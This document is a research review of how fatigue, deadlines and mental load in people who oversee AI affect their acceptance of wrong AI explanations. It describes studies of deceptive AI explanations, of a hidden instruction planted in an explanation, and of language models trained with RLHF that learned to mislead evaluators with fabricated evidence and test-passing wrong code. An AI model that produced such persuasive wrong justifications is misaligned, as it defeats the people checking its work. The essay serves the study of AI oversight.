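# Fatigue, time pressure and mental load in people who oversee AI, and their acceptance of wrong AI explanations

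## What an overseer does and how mistaken acceptance is measured

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having a person accept, reject or correct what an AI system produces or proposes to do. Hospitals, software companies and AI developers rely on it, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. According to Langer, Lazar and Baum's summary of Article 14 of the Act, overseers should understand what a system can and cannot do, stay aware of their own tendency to overtrust it, and override or stop it when necessary. But the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, warned that adding a human to an automated decision does little by itself to prevent harmful results.

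People who oversee AI lose sleep, sit through long sessions, face deadlines and have other things to do at the same time. The system they check often supplies fluent explanations for its mistakes as well as for its correct work. A *wrong justification* is an explanation that a model gives for a mistaken output or action, whether or not the model meant to mislead. Research on tired pilots, doctors and baggage screeners is decades older than these systems. How much of it applies to overseeing AI depends on what an overseer does and on what a study counts as accepting something wrong.

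### Three overseers

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) presents a framework that divides human oversight into monitoring (knowing what the system is doing and where the risks lie) and intervention (having the opportunity, skill and resources to stop or change it). A developer, a doctor and a rater all do both, but they check very different material.

An AI coding agent is a language model that can run commands and change files on a developer's behalf. Partway through a task, it stops to request permission, and the developer approves or refuses. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use such agents and distinguished approving actions from reviewing finished code. The two checks protect against different harms, because a command can delete data, or a file read can expose a password, without leaving any trace in the code. Developers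 who reviewed code carefully were not significantly more careful when approving actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest. Because these figures are self-reported, they don't measure the catch rate, which is the share of wrong outputs or actions that an overseer rejects. Close review may not help much anyway when the prompt shows a command but not its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

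A doctor reading a scan with AI advice is better placed to check that advice, because the image itself is available. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), physicians received chest X-rays with a suggested diagnosis, sometimes with a mark on the image showing where the condition was. In *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024) compared several forms of AI feedback for radiographers who write up the findings on images. These included heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the AI's decision. The researchers looked at trust and at how often the radiographers changed their decision.

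The rater grades what a model has written, and developers use the grades to train and test models. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had 475 people recruited through Prolific judge whether AI-written sentences were factually accurate, using their own web searches. They completed about 25 ratings an hour and were right 75.1% of the time, while an AI rater was right 87.7% of the time on the same sentences. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest, the people's majority vote was right in 71.3% of cases and the AI in 60.5%. A rater may therefore be checking a system that is more accurate than the rater on average but less accurate on the cases that need a human.

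### Output, advice and explanation

The *output* is what the overseer judges, *advice* is a recommendation about what to decide, and an *explanation* is the reasons given for either. A rater with an AI assistant sees all three separately: the model's sentence, the assistant's label ("inaccurate"), and the reasoning behind the label. For the doctor, the AI's diagnosis is both output and advice. The developer sees a command (the output), a request to run it that works as advice to approve, and perhaps the agent's explanation that the folder holds only temporary files. If the folder in fact holds customer records, that explanation is a wrong justification.

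Many experiments vary only the advice, so they cannot measure what the explanation added. If doctors do worse with a wrong diagnosis on the screen than with none, the diagnosis alone may be responsible. To measure the explanation's effect, an experimenter has to keep the wrong output fixed and change the explanation. The X-ray experiment varied the mark on the image separately from the diagnosis, but every diagnosis was correct, so it could not measure mistaken acceptance. Jain and colleagues tested ten versions of their assistant with different mixtures of search results, selected evidence, reasoning, judgments and confidence. They report over-reliance when the display included explanation, confidence and labels, and better-placed trust when it included only search results and evidence.

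### Four states

Everyday speech would call almost any worn-down overseer "tired". Four different things can be going on.

A *vigilance decrement* is a fall in the detection of rare events during a monitoring session. For example, a well-rested developer with no deadline and no other task might watch an agent's log for an hour in which nearly every action is sound. If the developer would catch a bad action in the first ten minutes but miss the same one in the last ten, that is a vigilance decrement without lost sleep or time pressure. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports a separate phenomenon, a drift towards approval over many reviews of AI agents' code rather than within one session.

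*Fatigue* is a person's reduced capacity or willingness to make an effort after lost sleep, long hours or prolonged work. People confuse it with a decrement, which is a pattern in the results, because prolonged work can cause both. A radiologist who has been up all night is fatigued when she opens the first scan of the morning, even with no queue and no time limit, but a decrement can't appear before the session has got under way.

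*Time pressure* means having less time for a decision than the person would otherwise take. The ten-second countdown for pathologists judging single images in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) is a nearly pure example. *Cognitive load* is the demand that a task, and anything competing with it, places on working memory and attention at one moment. Even a rested developer with plenty of time carries a heavy load from the first minute if they follow three agents at once and have to remember which agent changed which file. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 58% of developers rated this kind of tracking, across files, sessions or agents, as very or extremely demanding.

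In real work, the four occur together. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. It suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Someone who has only the record of approvals cannot tell which of these led to them. The difference matters in practice because a break can interrupt a vigilance decrement but does not help an overseer who has only ten seconds to decide.

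### Automation bias and complacency

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of searching for evidence oneself. *Complacency* is checking an automated system less often than its error rate warrants. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) observed that researchers had typically treated the two separately, and proposed a single attention-based model for both. In the studies they reviewed, complacency appeared when manual tasks competed with the automated one for the operator's attention.

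Complacency means checking the AI's work too little, and it can go on for months without doing harm. A doctor who no longer opens patients' earlier scans because the AI has been right all week may well be complacent, even on days when the AI is right again. Automation bias affects the decision itself. It leads to commission errors, in which the person acts on wrong advice, and omission errors, in which the person misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

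*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) reviews evidence that people who verify less make more commission errors. It also describes some participants who followed wrong advice after opening enough information to see that it was wrong, which psychologists call looking without seeing. This is a problem for studies of wrong justifications, because a log of what the overseer opened does not show whether the overseer took it in.

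Definitions in the medical literature are sometimes looser. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) describes complacent users as least likely to catch errors when the system has been reliable, they have several tasks on hand and their shift is ending. This description doesn't separate the effects of workload and fatigue. Whether quick approval is complacent also depends on how often the requests are wrong. In the developer survey, 36% often approved internet or tool access without close review, and 21% did so for reading secrets and other sensitive files, but a survey of developers cannot establish how often such requests are wrong.

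### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose a hospital's night staff catch fewer of an AI's mistakes than its day staff. They may be worse at noticing mistakes, or they may notice them just as well but object less often. Signal detection theory, a mid-twentieth-century model of perception, distinguishes these two possibilities. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes it as a framework for the oversight of AI.

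In the model, the overseer forms an impression of how wrong each case looks and objects when that impression passes a threshold. The impressions follow two bell curves of the same width, one for sound cases and one with a higher average for wrong cases. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages. A positive c means that the threshold is above the midpoint, so the overseer needs more suspicion before objecting.

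With the wrong case as the signal, a hit is the rejection of a wrong case and a *false alarm* is the rejection of a sound one. Let z be the function that converts a proportion into standard deviations on the bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Then:

z(catch rate) = d′/2 − c

z(false-alarm rate) = −d′/2 − c

Subtracting the second line from the first gives d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate). Adding them gives c = −½[z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], the form used in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026). Both d′ and c can therefore be calculated from the two observed rates.

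The table compares three hypothetical overseers, one rested and two tired (Ana and Ben). The last three columns apply each overseer's rates to 1,000 cases, of which 50 are wrong, a *prevalence* of 5%.

| Overseer | d′ | c | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Wrong cases caught (of 50) | Sound cases rejected (of 950) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 2 | 0 | 84% | 16% | 42 | 151 | 84% |
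| Ana | 2 | 1 | 50% | 2% | 25 | 22 | 95% |
| Ben | 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 16% | 25 | 151 | 82% |

Ana and Ben both miss half of the wrong cases, for different reasons. Ana can tell wrong from sound as well as the rested overseer can, and has raised her bar. Ben's bar stands exactly where the rested overseer's does, one standard deviation above the average sound case, which is why his false-alarm rate is the same. What has changed for Ben is that wrong cases no longer look so wrong. (His c is 0.5 only because the midpoint has moved towards the sound cases.)

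Ana and Ben therefore need different help. Persuading Ana to object as readily as before would return her to catching 84% of wrong cases and rejecting 16% of sound ones. If Ben were pressed until he also caught 84%, his c would fall to −0.5 and he would reject half of all sound cases. He needs rest, more time, or a display that makes errors easier to see.

Overall accuracy is a bad guide here. Ana scores highest of the three, but an overseer who simply approved all 1,000 cases would also score 95%. A high criterion is not always a fault either. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains that the best criterion depends on the value of each kind of right and wrong decision. At a prevalence of 5% and a d′ of 2, a c of 0 is best only if catching a wrong case is worth 19 times as much as accepting a sound one. If both were worth the same, the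 best c would be about 1.5, which is laxer than Ana's.

In *EduPanel* (2026), which did not study fatigue, experts checked an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the errors and rejected 10% of the correct outputs. These rates give a d′ of about 1.1 and a c of about 0.7, which indicate modest sensitivity and some reluctance to object. The experts caught larger errors more often, at 55% of planted errors of four points compared with 29% of those of two points.

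*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily one might misread a change in performance. Its overseers were five language models, which limits what the result can tell us about people, but the experiment was well designed. The recommendation and the evidence stayed fixed, and only the written account of how the recommendation came about grew longer and more thorough-looking. The catch rate for wrong recommendations stayed between 99.3% and 100%, while in the most affected model the rejection of *correct* recommendations rose from 58% to 96%. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a shift in criterion towards suspicion. The rise in false alarms is solid, but the division of the change between d′ and c is less certain than their interpretation suggests, because true catch rates of 99% and 99.99% differ by 1.4 in z yet look much alike in the 57 trials that each model had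 per condition.

Research on misinformation makes the same distinction. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, treat true statements as the signal, so their "false alarm" means accepting a falsehood, the reverse of the usage here. They point out that people may believe false claims because they cannot tell them from true ones or because they accept nearly everything, and that training people to tell the two apart would probably do little for the second group. They also describe a third cause, a lower threshold for claims that suit one's own views. An overseer might similarly apply a lower threshold to outputs that come with a fluent explanation, and a single c averaged over all cases would hide this.

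### Changes of mind

Some studies have people judge each case alone before they see the AI's view. This lets researchers count *negative consultations*, cases in which a person drops a correct judgment after seeing wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues counted 38 in 560 AI-aided estimates, or about 7%.

The denominator includes every estimate, even those where the AI was right or the person was wrong from the start, and a negative consultation could not occur in either case. If only a fifth of the estimates could have produced one, the same 38 cases would mean that people gave way to the AI's error about a third of the time. Because the two judgments were made two weeks apart, ordinary inconsistency can also be mistaken for the AI's influence. The measure leaves out people whose initial wrong judgment the AI confirmed, as well as those who never formed a first judgment, which is the normal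 situation for a developer facing a permission prompt.

Researchers can work around the missing first judgment by comparing people with and without assistance, separately for items the AI got right and items it got wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) did this on 122 items where the AI's confidence was low. One form of assistance raised human accuracy well above the baseline on the 46 items the AI got right, but did not meaningfully improve it on the 76 the AI got wrong.

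For answers on a scale there is the *weight of advice*, the shift towards the advice divided by the initial gap:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A rater who first gives an answer 40 points, sees that the AI gave it 80 and settles on 60 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 1 means they adopted it, and a negative value means they moved away from it. The measure does not account for whether the advice was good. Rosbach and colleagues cite an estimate that a weight of about 0.5 is roughly rational for well-meant, independent advice, and that people typically give such advice a weight of 0.3.

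The formula also fails when the first estimate and the advice agree, because it divides by zero, so cases where the AI confirmed a shared mistake drop out. When the two nearly agree, small changes can produce large weights. For example, a first estimate of 50, advice of 52 and a final answer of 56 give a weight of 3. Researchers often clip such values to the range from 0 to 1, which can hide how far people moved. A normalised version divides the size of the shift by the sum of that shift and the remaining distance between the final answer and the advice. It stays between 0 and 1 but doesn't show whether the person moved toward the advice or away from it. With a first estimate of 40 and advice of 80, final answers of 50 and 20 both score 0.25.

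Both measures also rely on people acting on the errors they notice, which the experts in *EduPanel* mostly did not do. They objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs, but revised their own ratings in 21% of instances where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. Judging by revisions alone, they would seem barely able to tell wrong outputs from correct ones.

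## What makes a wrong explanation convincing to a rested reviewer

People accept a good deal of wrong AI advice even when nobody has tired or hurried them. Any effect of a night shift or a deadline adds to that baseline. "Rested" here means only that the researchers did nothing to tire their participants. One of the experiments on explanations did set time limits, so it is weaker evidence about unhurried reviewers.

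### Wrong advice with no explanation

Radiologists use a standard scale, BI-RADS, to categorize mammograms by how suspicious the findings look. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists categorized 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested category. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the supposed AI seem reliable. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

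| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced group was correct more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly.

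The table compares cases with right and wrong suggestions, and the radiologists had a suggestion for every case. It therefore doesn't show how they would have rated the 12 mammograms alone, and part of the 60-point gap among inexperienced readers may be the help that correct suggestions gave them. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make, and that no patient depended on the readings. (A high error rate could also have put the readers on their guard, so it is hard to say in which direction it pushed the result.)

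In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 brain scans both with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm where there was none. Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. With only 30 readings per group, the last result is weak evidence that experts are unaffected by the AI's mistakes, especially given the mammography figures.

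AI advice can also be wrong because it leaves something out. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had failed to mark, the median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. In another experiment in the same review, researchers gave physicians identical wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert, and accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Much apparent deference to machines may just be how people take advice when they are unsure.

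### What an explanation adds

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, isolated the effect of the explanation by keeping the AI's prediction the same and changing what came with it. Their 320 online participants each judged 20 people from a short table of facts. Half used census data to judge whether a person's income was above a threshold, and the other half judged whether a secondary-school student would pass a course.

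Each dataset had four groups of 40 participants. One group saw only the prediction. The other three also saw an explanation by GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which the researchers had prompted to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations were similar in length and difficulty. They always argued for the prediction, and the predictions were right only about 70% of the time, so participants in these three groups saw several wrong explanations.

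The researchers had expected that more persuasive explanations would make people follow the AI more and get fewer answers right. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.44), but reliance, meaning how often participants followed the prediction, did (p = 0.03). Reliance was significantly higher with a neutral explanation than with the bare prediction, and marginally higher with a persuasive one. It tapered off with extremely persuasive explanations, which used exaggerated and manipulative language. Participants took much longer to answer after reading these, and may have noticed the attempt to persuade them.

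It is odd that people followed a mostly correct AI more often and did not become more accurate. With an AI that is right 70% of the time:

change in accuracy = 0.7 × (rise in following right predictions) − 0.3 × (rise in following wrong predictions)

For accuracy to stay level, reliance has to rise more than twice as much on wrong predictions as on right ones. An analysis by Marusich and colleagues fits this. Participants who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong, and explanations narrowed that difference because much of the extra reliance came on wrong predictions. That would mean explanations made participants worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones, as well as more willing to accept predictions in general. But the analysis was not part of the registered plan. And if reliance had risen by five points on right and wrong predictions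 alike, accuracy would have gone up by only two points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. There is firmer evidence that explanations made people agree with the AI more than that they did so mostly when it was wrong.

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of explanations meant to mislead. In it, 1,192 people rated statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict, and rated the statements again. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw reasons written by GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. About half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong.

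For news headlines, a wrong verdict without reasons raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Reasons added another 0.32 and 0.72 points. In both cases, then, the bare verdict accounts for about 70% of the total shift. (The trivia half of the experiment deserves less weight. One printed example counts "the black box in a plane is black" as true and treats an explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders really are orange.)

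Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They did not preregister this comparison, and the difference may simply arise because an honest verdict often confirms what the reader already thinks, which leaves little to change.

Knowing more or thinking harder did not reliably protect people from being misled. People who did well on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were not significantly less affected. People who rated themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were slightly more inclined to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. Those who received language-model advice with serious errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately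 than those who received the unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped.

### Agreement, length and tone

A wrong explanation could convince a rested reviewer because it agrees with their first impression, is long, sounds confident, reads fluently, or appears to offer evidence. These features tend to occur together, and experimenters have rarely varied one while holding the others constant.

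When an AI agrees with reviewers, its wrong explanations convince them mainly because they stop reading. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), participants predicted which university students would drop out. The 283 people in the analysis made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. They spent 54% as long on the final choice when the AI agreed with their first choice as when it disagreed.

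The researchers also hid an instruction inside one explanation, telling the reader to pick the wrong option. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. In all of those trials, the AI had agreed with the participant's first choice. Participants reversed a choice that the AI had just confirmed in only 0.68% of all cases. So a mistake shared by the reviewer and the AI will almost certainly go uncorrected, and the quality of the explanation hardly matters because few people look at it closely. A developer who already expects a command to be harmless is in much the same position.

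People did pay attention when the AI disagreed with their first choice. They switched to its suggestion in 34% of the cases where they were right and it was wrong, and in 48% of the cases where they were wrong and it was right. The 34% is a rate of negative consultation, correctly calculated over only the cases where it could happen. People who had spent longer on their first choice were less likely to abandon it.

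Spillner and colleagues presented the same information about the AI's reasons as coloured highlights in the data table, as a bar chart, and as written text. Compared with no explanation, the text quadrupled the time people spent and multiplied the odds of switching to the AI's answer by roughly 6.5 (with a confidence interval from about 2 to 22). Highlights had no significant effect on switching. Among participants with no experience of AI, those who read the text switched to wrong suggestions 73% of the time and to right ones 77% of the time, so they barely distinguished between the two. Participants with AI experience switched 37% and 51% of the time, respectively. The 73% rate does not look like the result of careful reading, though the study was exploratory and the split by experience is descriptive.

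The text was longer than the other displays and in a different format, so this comparison can't separate the effect of length from that of format. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2024) tested length more directly and found that longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers, even when the extra words made the answers no more accurate. The language-model overseers tested by Chen and colleagues reacted the opposite way.

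Very short explanations may have little effect on whether people accept advice. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, gave nurses and shift planners advice on changing a rota, with brief reasons such as "reduction of overstaffing". They liked the reasons, but seeing them did not significantly change how often they accepted the advice. It is unclear whether this is because the reasons were so brief or because planners know their own wards.

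On tone, Steyvers and colleagues compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence in them. When they reworded the explanations to reflect that internal confidence, the gap shrank and people became better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, so the original wording had evidently left out useful information about the model's confidence. The method depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong, and a mistake that the model rates as near certain would still sound certain. The extreme group in Marusich and colleagues' experiment suggests that a writer can overdo the certainty, although those explanations differed from the neutral ones in more than tone.

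### Fluency and apparent evidence

Most chatbots are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, and developers train a second model to predict those ratings. They then train the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. If raters approve of wrong answers that look right, this training can reward the model for producing them.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared small language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In one task, 35 evaluators read a model's answer to a question about a long passage and its argument for that answer, then chose between two options. In the other, ten students with programming experience judged whether a model's program was correct, and they could run it and write their own tests.

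The training hardly improved the models' correctness, but people approved their work more often. On the reading questions, evaluators accepted 41% of wrong answers before the training and 65% after it. With a second version of the reward, acceptance rose from 47% to 70%, and for wrong programs it rose from 30% to 48%. In the first comparison, overall approval rose by only 6 points, so approval of *correct* answers probably fell. This suggests that evaluators became worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones, whether or not they also became more willing to approve answers in general. After the training, they were wrong on 58.5% of the questions, which is worse than chance.

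They had not become lazier. Evaluators of the reading answers used up their full time in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. What had changed was the material:

- Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the untrained model's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or beside the point. The trained model produced plausible statistics, or picked real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer.
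- The untrained model sometimes began by defending one option and finished by defending the other. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and their fallacies were harder to spot.
- Wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first test that an evaluator wrote, whereas the trained model's could pass all three to five. They were also harder to read, which pushed evaluators to rely on those tests.

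This is the best evidence on fluency and apparent evidence, but the evaluators had only three minutes per question and ten per program. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or somewhat under 4,000 words, which would take an ordinary reader about a quarter of an hour, so the evaluators had to rely on the argument they were shown. The limit was the same before and after training, so it cannot explain the rise alone, but it may well have enlarged it.

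*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) examines the study's code and challenges its account of why the models became misleading. The model that supplied the reward did not receive the story that the answers were about. The model in training received a version cut so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable from it, so it could hardly learn to answer correctly and was left to learn to sound correct. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems in one of the three settings and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell.

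Chandna and colleagues persuasively dispute the claim that an ordinary training process produced the effect. They accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they did not repeat the human part of the study. However the wrong answers became so polished, people in the experiment accepted many more of them, which is the result relevant to oversight.

### When an explanation exposes the mistake

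The untrained model's muddled arguments show that an explanation can also reveal a mistake, provided the flaw is visible to someone who has not redone the work. In Danry and colleagues' experiment, some explanations were logically invalid, meaning that the reasons could be true without the verdict following from them. For example, one argued that a headline about the broadcaster Newsmax planning to expand was true because Newsmax had backed Donald Trump and hired his former campaign manager. Invalid deceptive explanations left belief in false headlines 0.35 points lower than valid ones did. That is about the same as the 0.32 points that reasons had added to a bare verdict, so a visibly bad argument may be no more persuasive than a verdict with no argument. For true headlines, the difference was not significant.

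Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, found signs that explanations both helped and harmed in the same experiment. They asked 200 people to judge whether cars were worth more than $15,000, with advice from an AI set up to be wrong half the time. About half the participants also saw which features of the car influenced each estimate. Afterwards, everyone answered questions about how clear the AI's reasoning was, how competent the AI seemed, and how responsible it was for the outcome.

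People who found the AI's reasoning clear had fewer negative consultations when trust and responsibility were held constant (path coefficient −0.26). But they also tended to trust the AI's competence more and assign it more responsibility, and both were associated with more negative consultations (+0.43 in total), which made the net association +0.17. Only the display was randomised, though, and following the AI may have led people to say afterwards that they trusted it. The plain correlation between seeing explanations and negative consultations was 0.105, too small to distinguish from zero with 200 people. The experiment makes it plausible that one explanation can both increase and reduce scrutiny, but it doesn't establish that explanations did harm on balance.

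The most encouraging results come from Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *It Matters How You Say It*. They had 98 people judge 40 factual claims, with advice available on request in eight styles. Accuracy rose most when the advice gave a direct verdict based on the decisive Wikipedia evidence or took the reader through the logic step by step. The benefit of the direct verdict is unsurprising, since its evidence was sound, and it fits the finding by Jain and colleagues that raters placed their trust better when they saw evidence without the AI's argument.

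More surprisingly, accuracy also improved modestly with advice that the researchers had written to mislead, and with advice containing deliberate absurdities. Sabouri and colleagues suggest that people who notice an adviser is unreliable examine the claim itself more closely. Each style had only five claims of its own, so easier claims could account for some of the differences. Unreliable advisers were also unusually easy to spot, because a picture identified each one and participants learned immediately after every claim whether they had judged it correctly. Someone approving an AI agent's commands may not learn for weeks, if ever, that one was a mistake.

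## The argument that a tired or hurried overseer is easier to persuade

Since rested people accept so many wrong justifications, it is natural to expect worn-down people to accept more. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Checking a justification takes effort.
2. Fatigue, deadlines and competing tasks reduce the effort people make.
3. With less effort, people judge by surface cues, such as how confident or how long an explanation is.
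4. AI models supply those cues whether or not they are right.

If all four premises hold, tired or hurried overseers should accept more wrong justifications. The argument is sensible, but its support is patchy. In the main experiments behind premises 1 and 3, researchers distracted students or gave online workers harder puzzles, but did not deprive anyone of sleep.

### When checking is worth the effort

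People who accept an AI's mistakes may be making a choice rather than falling for a bias. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh the effort of checking the AI's answer, or of doing the task themselves, against what they gain by getting it right. They describe this in words, but the part about checking is easy to write as an inequality. An overseer checks if

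p × q × L > C

where p is the chance that the output is wrong, q is the chance that a check would find the error, L is the loss from letting an error through, and C is the cost of checking, in the same units as L.

Suppose that 2% of an agent's proposed commands are harmful, that a check catches half of the harmful ones, and that each one that gets through does 100 units of harm. A check then prevents 2% × 50% × 100 = 1 unit of harm on average. A reviewer who measures effort in the same units checks if the effort is 0.8 and doesn't if it is 1.5.

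Tiredness could raise the burden of a check from 0.8 to 1.5 for the same reviewer, since reading a script feels like more work at the end of a shift. A deadline could also raise it, because every minute spent on one command delays the others. A competing task could instead lower q. If a distracted reviewer finds only 35% of the harmful commands, a check is worth 0.7 and no longer justifies a burden of 0.8. A fluent explanation can lower the reviewer's estimate of p. Someone who has just read that a folder holds only temporary files may put the risk at 1% rather than 2%, which halves the value of checking.

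On this account, fatigue matters most when the decision whether to check is close. If a mistake would cost 10,000, a check is worth 100, and tiredness should almost never prevent it. That assumes the reviewer recognises the stakes and shares in them. An overseer whose bonus depends on clearing the queue may give little weight to customers' losses.

The inequality leaves out the chance that a check leads the reviewer to reject a sound command. If that happens with 5% of sound commands and each rejection does 10 units of harm, the expected harm is 98% × 5% × 10 = 0.49, and the check is worth only about 0.5.

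Skipping a check can also be the right decision. The reviewer for whom a check takes 1.5 units of effort and brings 1 unit of benefit is better off without it. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that where an AI is more accurate than people, following it blindly may do about as well as evaluating its answers. In Jain and colleagues' study, the AI was more accurate overall than the raters, so a rater with no time to search would usually have done better to accept its verdict, except when the AI's confidence was low. Such a rater would accept some wrong justifications, but not out of complacency.

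Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account by asking online workers which of a maze's four exits was the real one. A simulated AI suggested an answer that was right 80% of the time. When people saw only the suggestion, they accepted wrong suggestions more often in mazes of 25 by 25 squares than in mazes of 10 by 10. Highlighting the AI's route made no clear difference at either size. It did reduce mistaken acceptance at 50 by 50, where solving the maze alone was hard but following a coloured line was still fairly easy. Some people got the route as a written list of turns, which is tedious to trace. They accepted wrong answers more often than people with the highlighted route, and about as often as people with no explanation.

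Results from bigger mazes are ambiguous, because a bigger maze takes more effort to check and also makes the check less likely to succeed. A cleaner experiment changed only the reward. In hard mazes, 114 people earned 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, and they accepted fewer wrong answers at the higher rate. People also seem willing to give up money to avoid effort. In another experiment, they could trade some of their pay for the AI's help, and they valued the help more when the maze was harder and the explanation simpler, according to *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), a summary from Stanford's AI institute, HAI.

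The maze results support Premise 1, which would be weakened if people checked just as often when checking took more effort and nothing else changed. But mazes are a favourable case for explanations, because whenever the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall, and anyone who traced it would find the mistake. When the researchers coloured the route blue beyond the wall, the 15 people who saw this version accepted no wrong answers. A wrong justification from a language model rarely contains such an obvious flaw. Vasconcelos told Stanford HAI that developers have few techniques for producing explanations that take substantially less work to check than doing the task by hand.

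### Whether effort actually falls

Premise 2 has to be tested separately for fatigue, time pressure and mental load, because a result for one is weak evidence about the others. The definition of fatigue already includes reduced effort, so researchers have to find out whether a short night or a double shift leads people to check less. A deadline rules out some checks, but people can respond by working faster or by checking only the riskiest cases. A competing task takes up attention without making people less willing to try.

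Effort may not always fall, because people who know they are tired may compensate by taking more care. Sanders (1975) discussed the idea that distraction creates a conflict between two responses, which raises a person's drive and can improve performance on simple tasks. This probably has little bearing on reading a 200-line script, but it may apply to approving the fortieth routine prompt of the day, which is a fairly simple task.

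Tired people may also distrust their own judgment, and the effect is hard to predict. An overseer who feels unable to read a script properly might refuse the request or pass it to a colleague, but might instead leave the decision to the AI.

The premise is false for a given state, such as fatigue, if people in that state open as many files, run as many tests and spend as long on each justification as they do when rested. They might still accept more wrong justifications, because the effort people put into checking does not always match their success, as Wen and colleagues' experiment with evaluators showed.

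### Weak arguments and strong ones

Premise 3 comes from research on persuasion. In the 1980s, the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the *elaboration likelihood model*, in which "elaboration" means thinking about the content of a message. People who are willing and able to think take the *central route*, where they weigh the arguments and are persuaded more by good ones than bad ones. People who lack the motivation or the ability take the *peripheral route* and rely on cues that require no thought about the arguments. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* lists a speaker's apparent expertise, the number of arguments and the listener's mood among these cues. The two routes are the ends of a scale, and people often use some of both.

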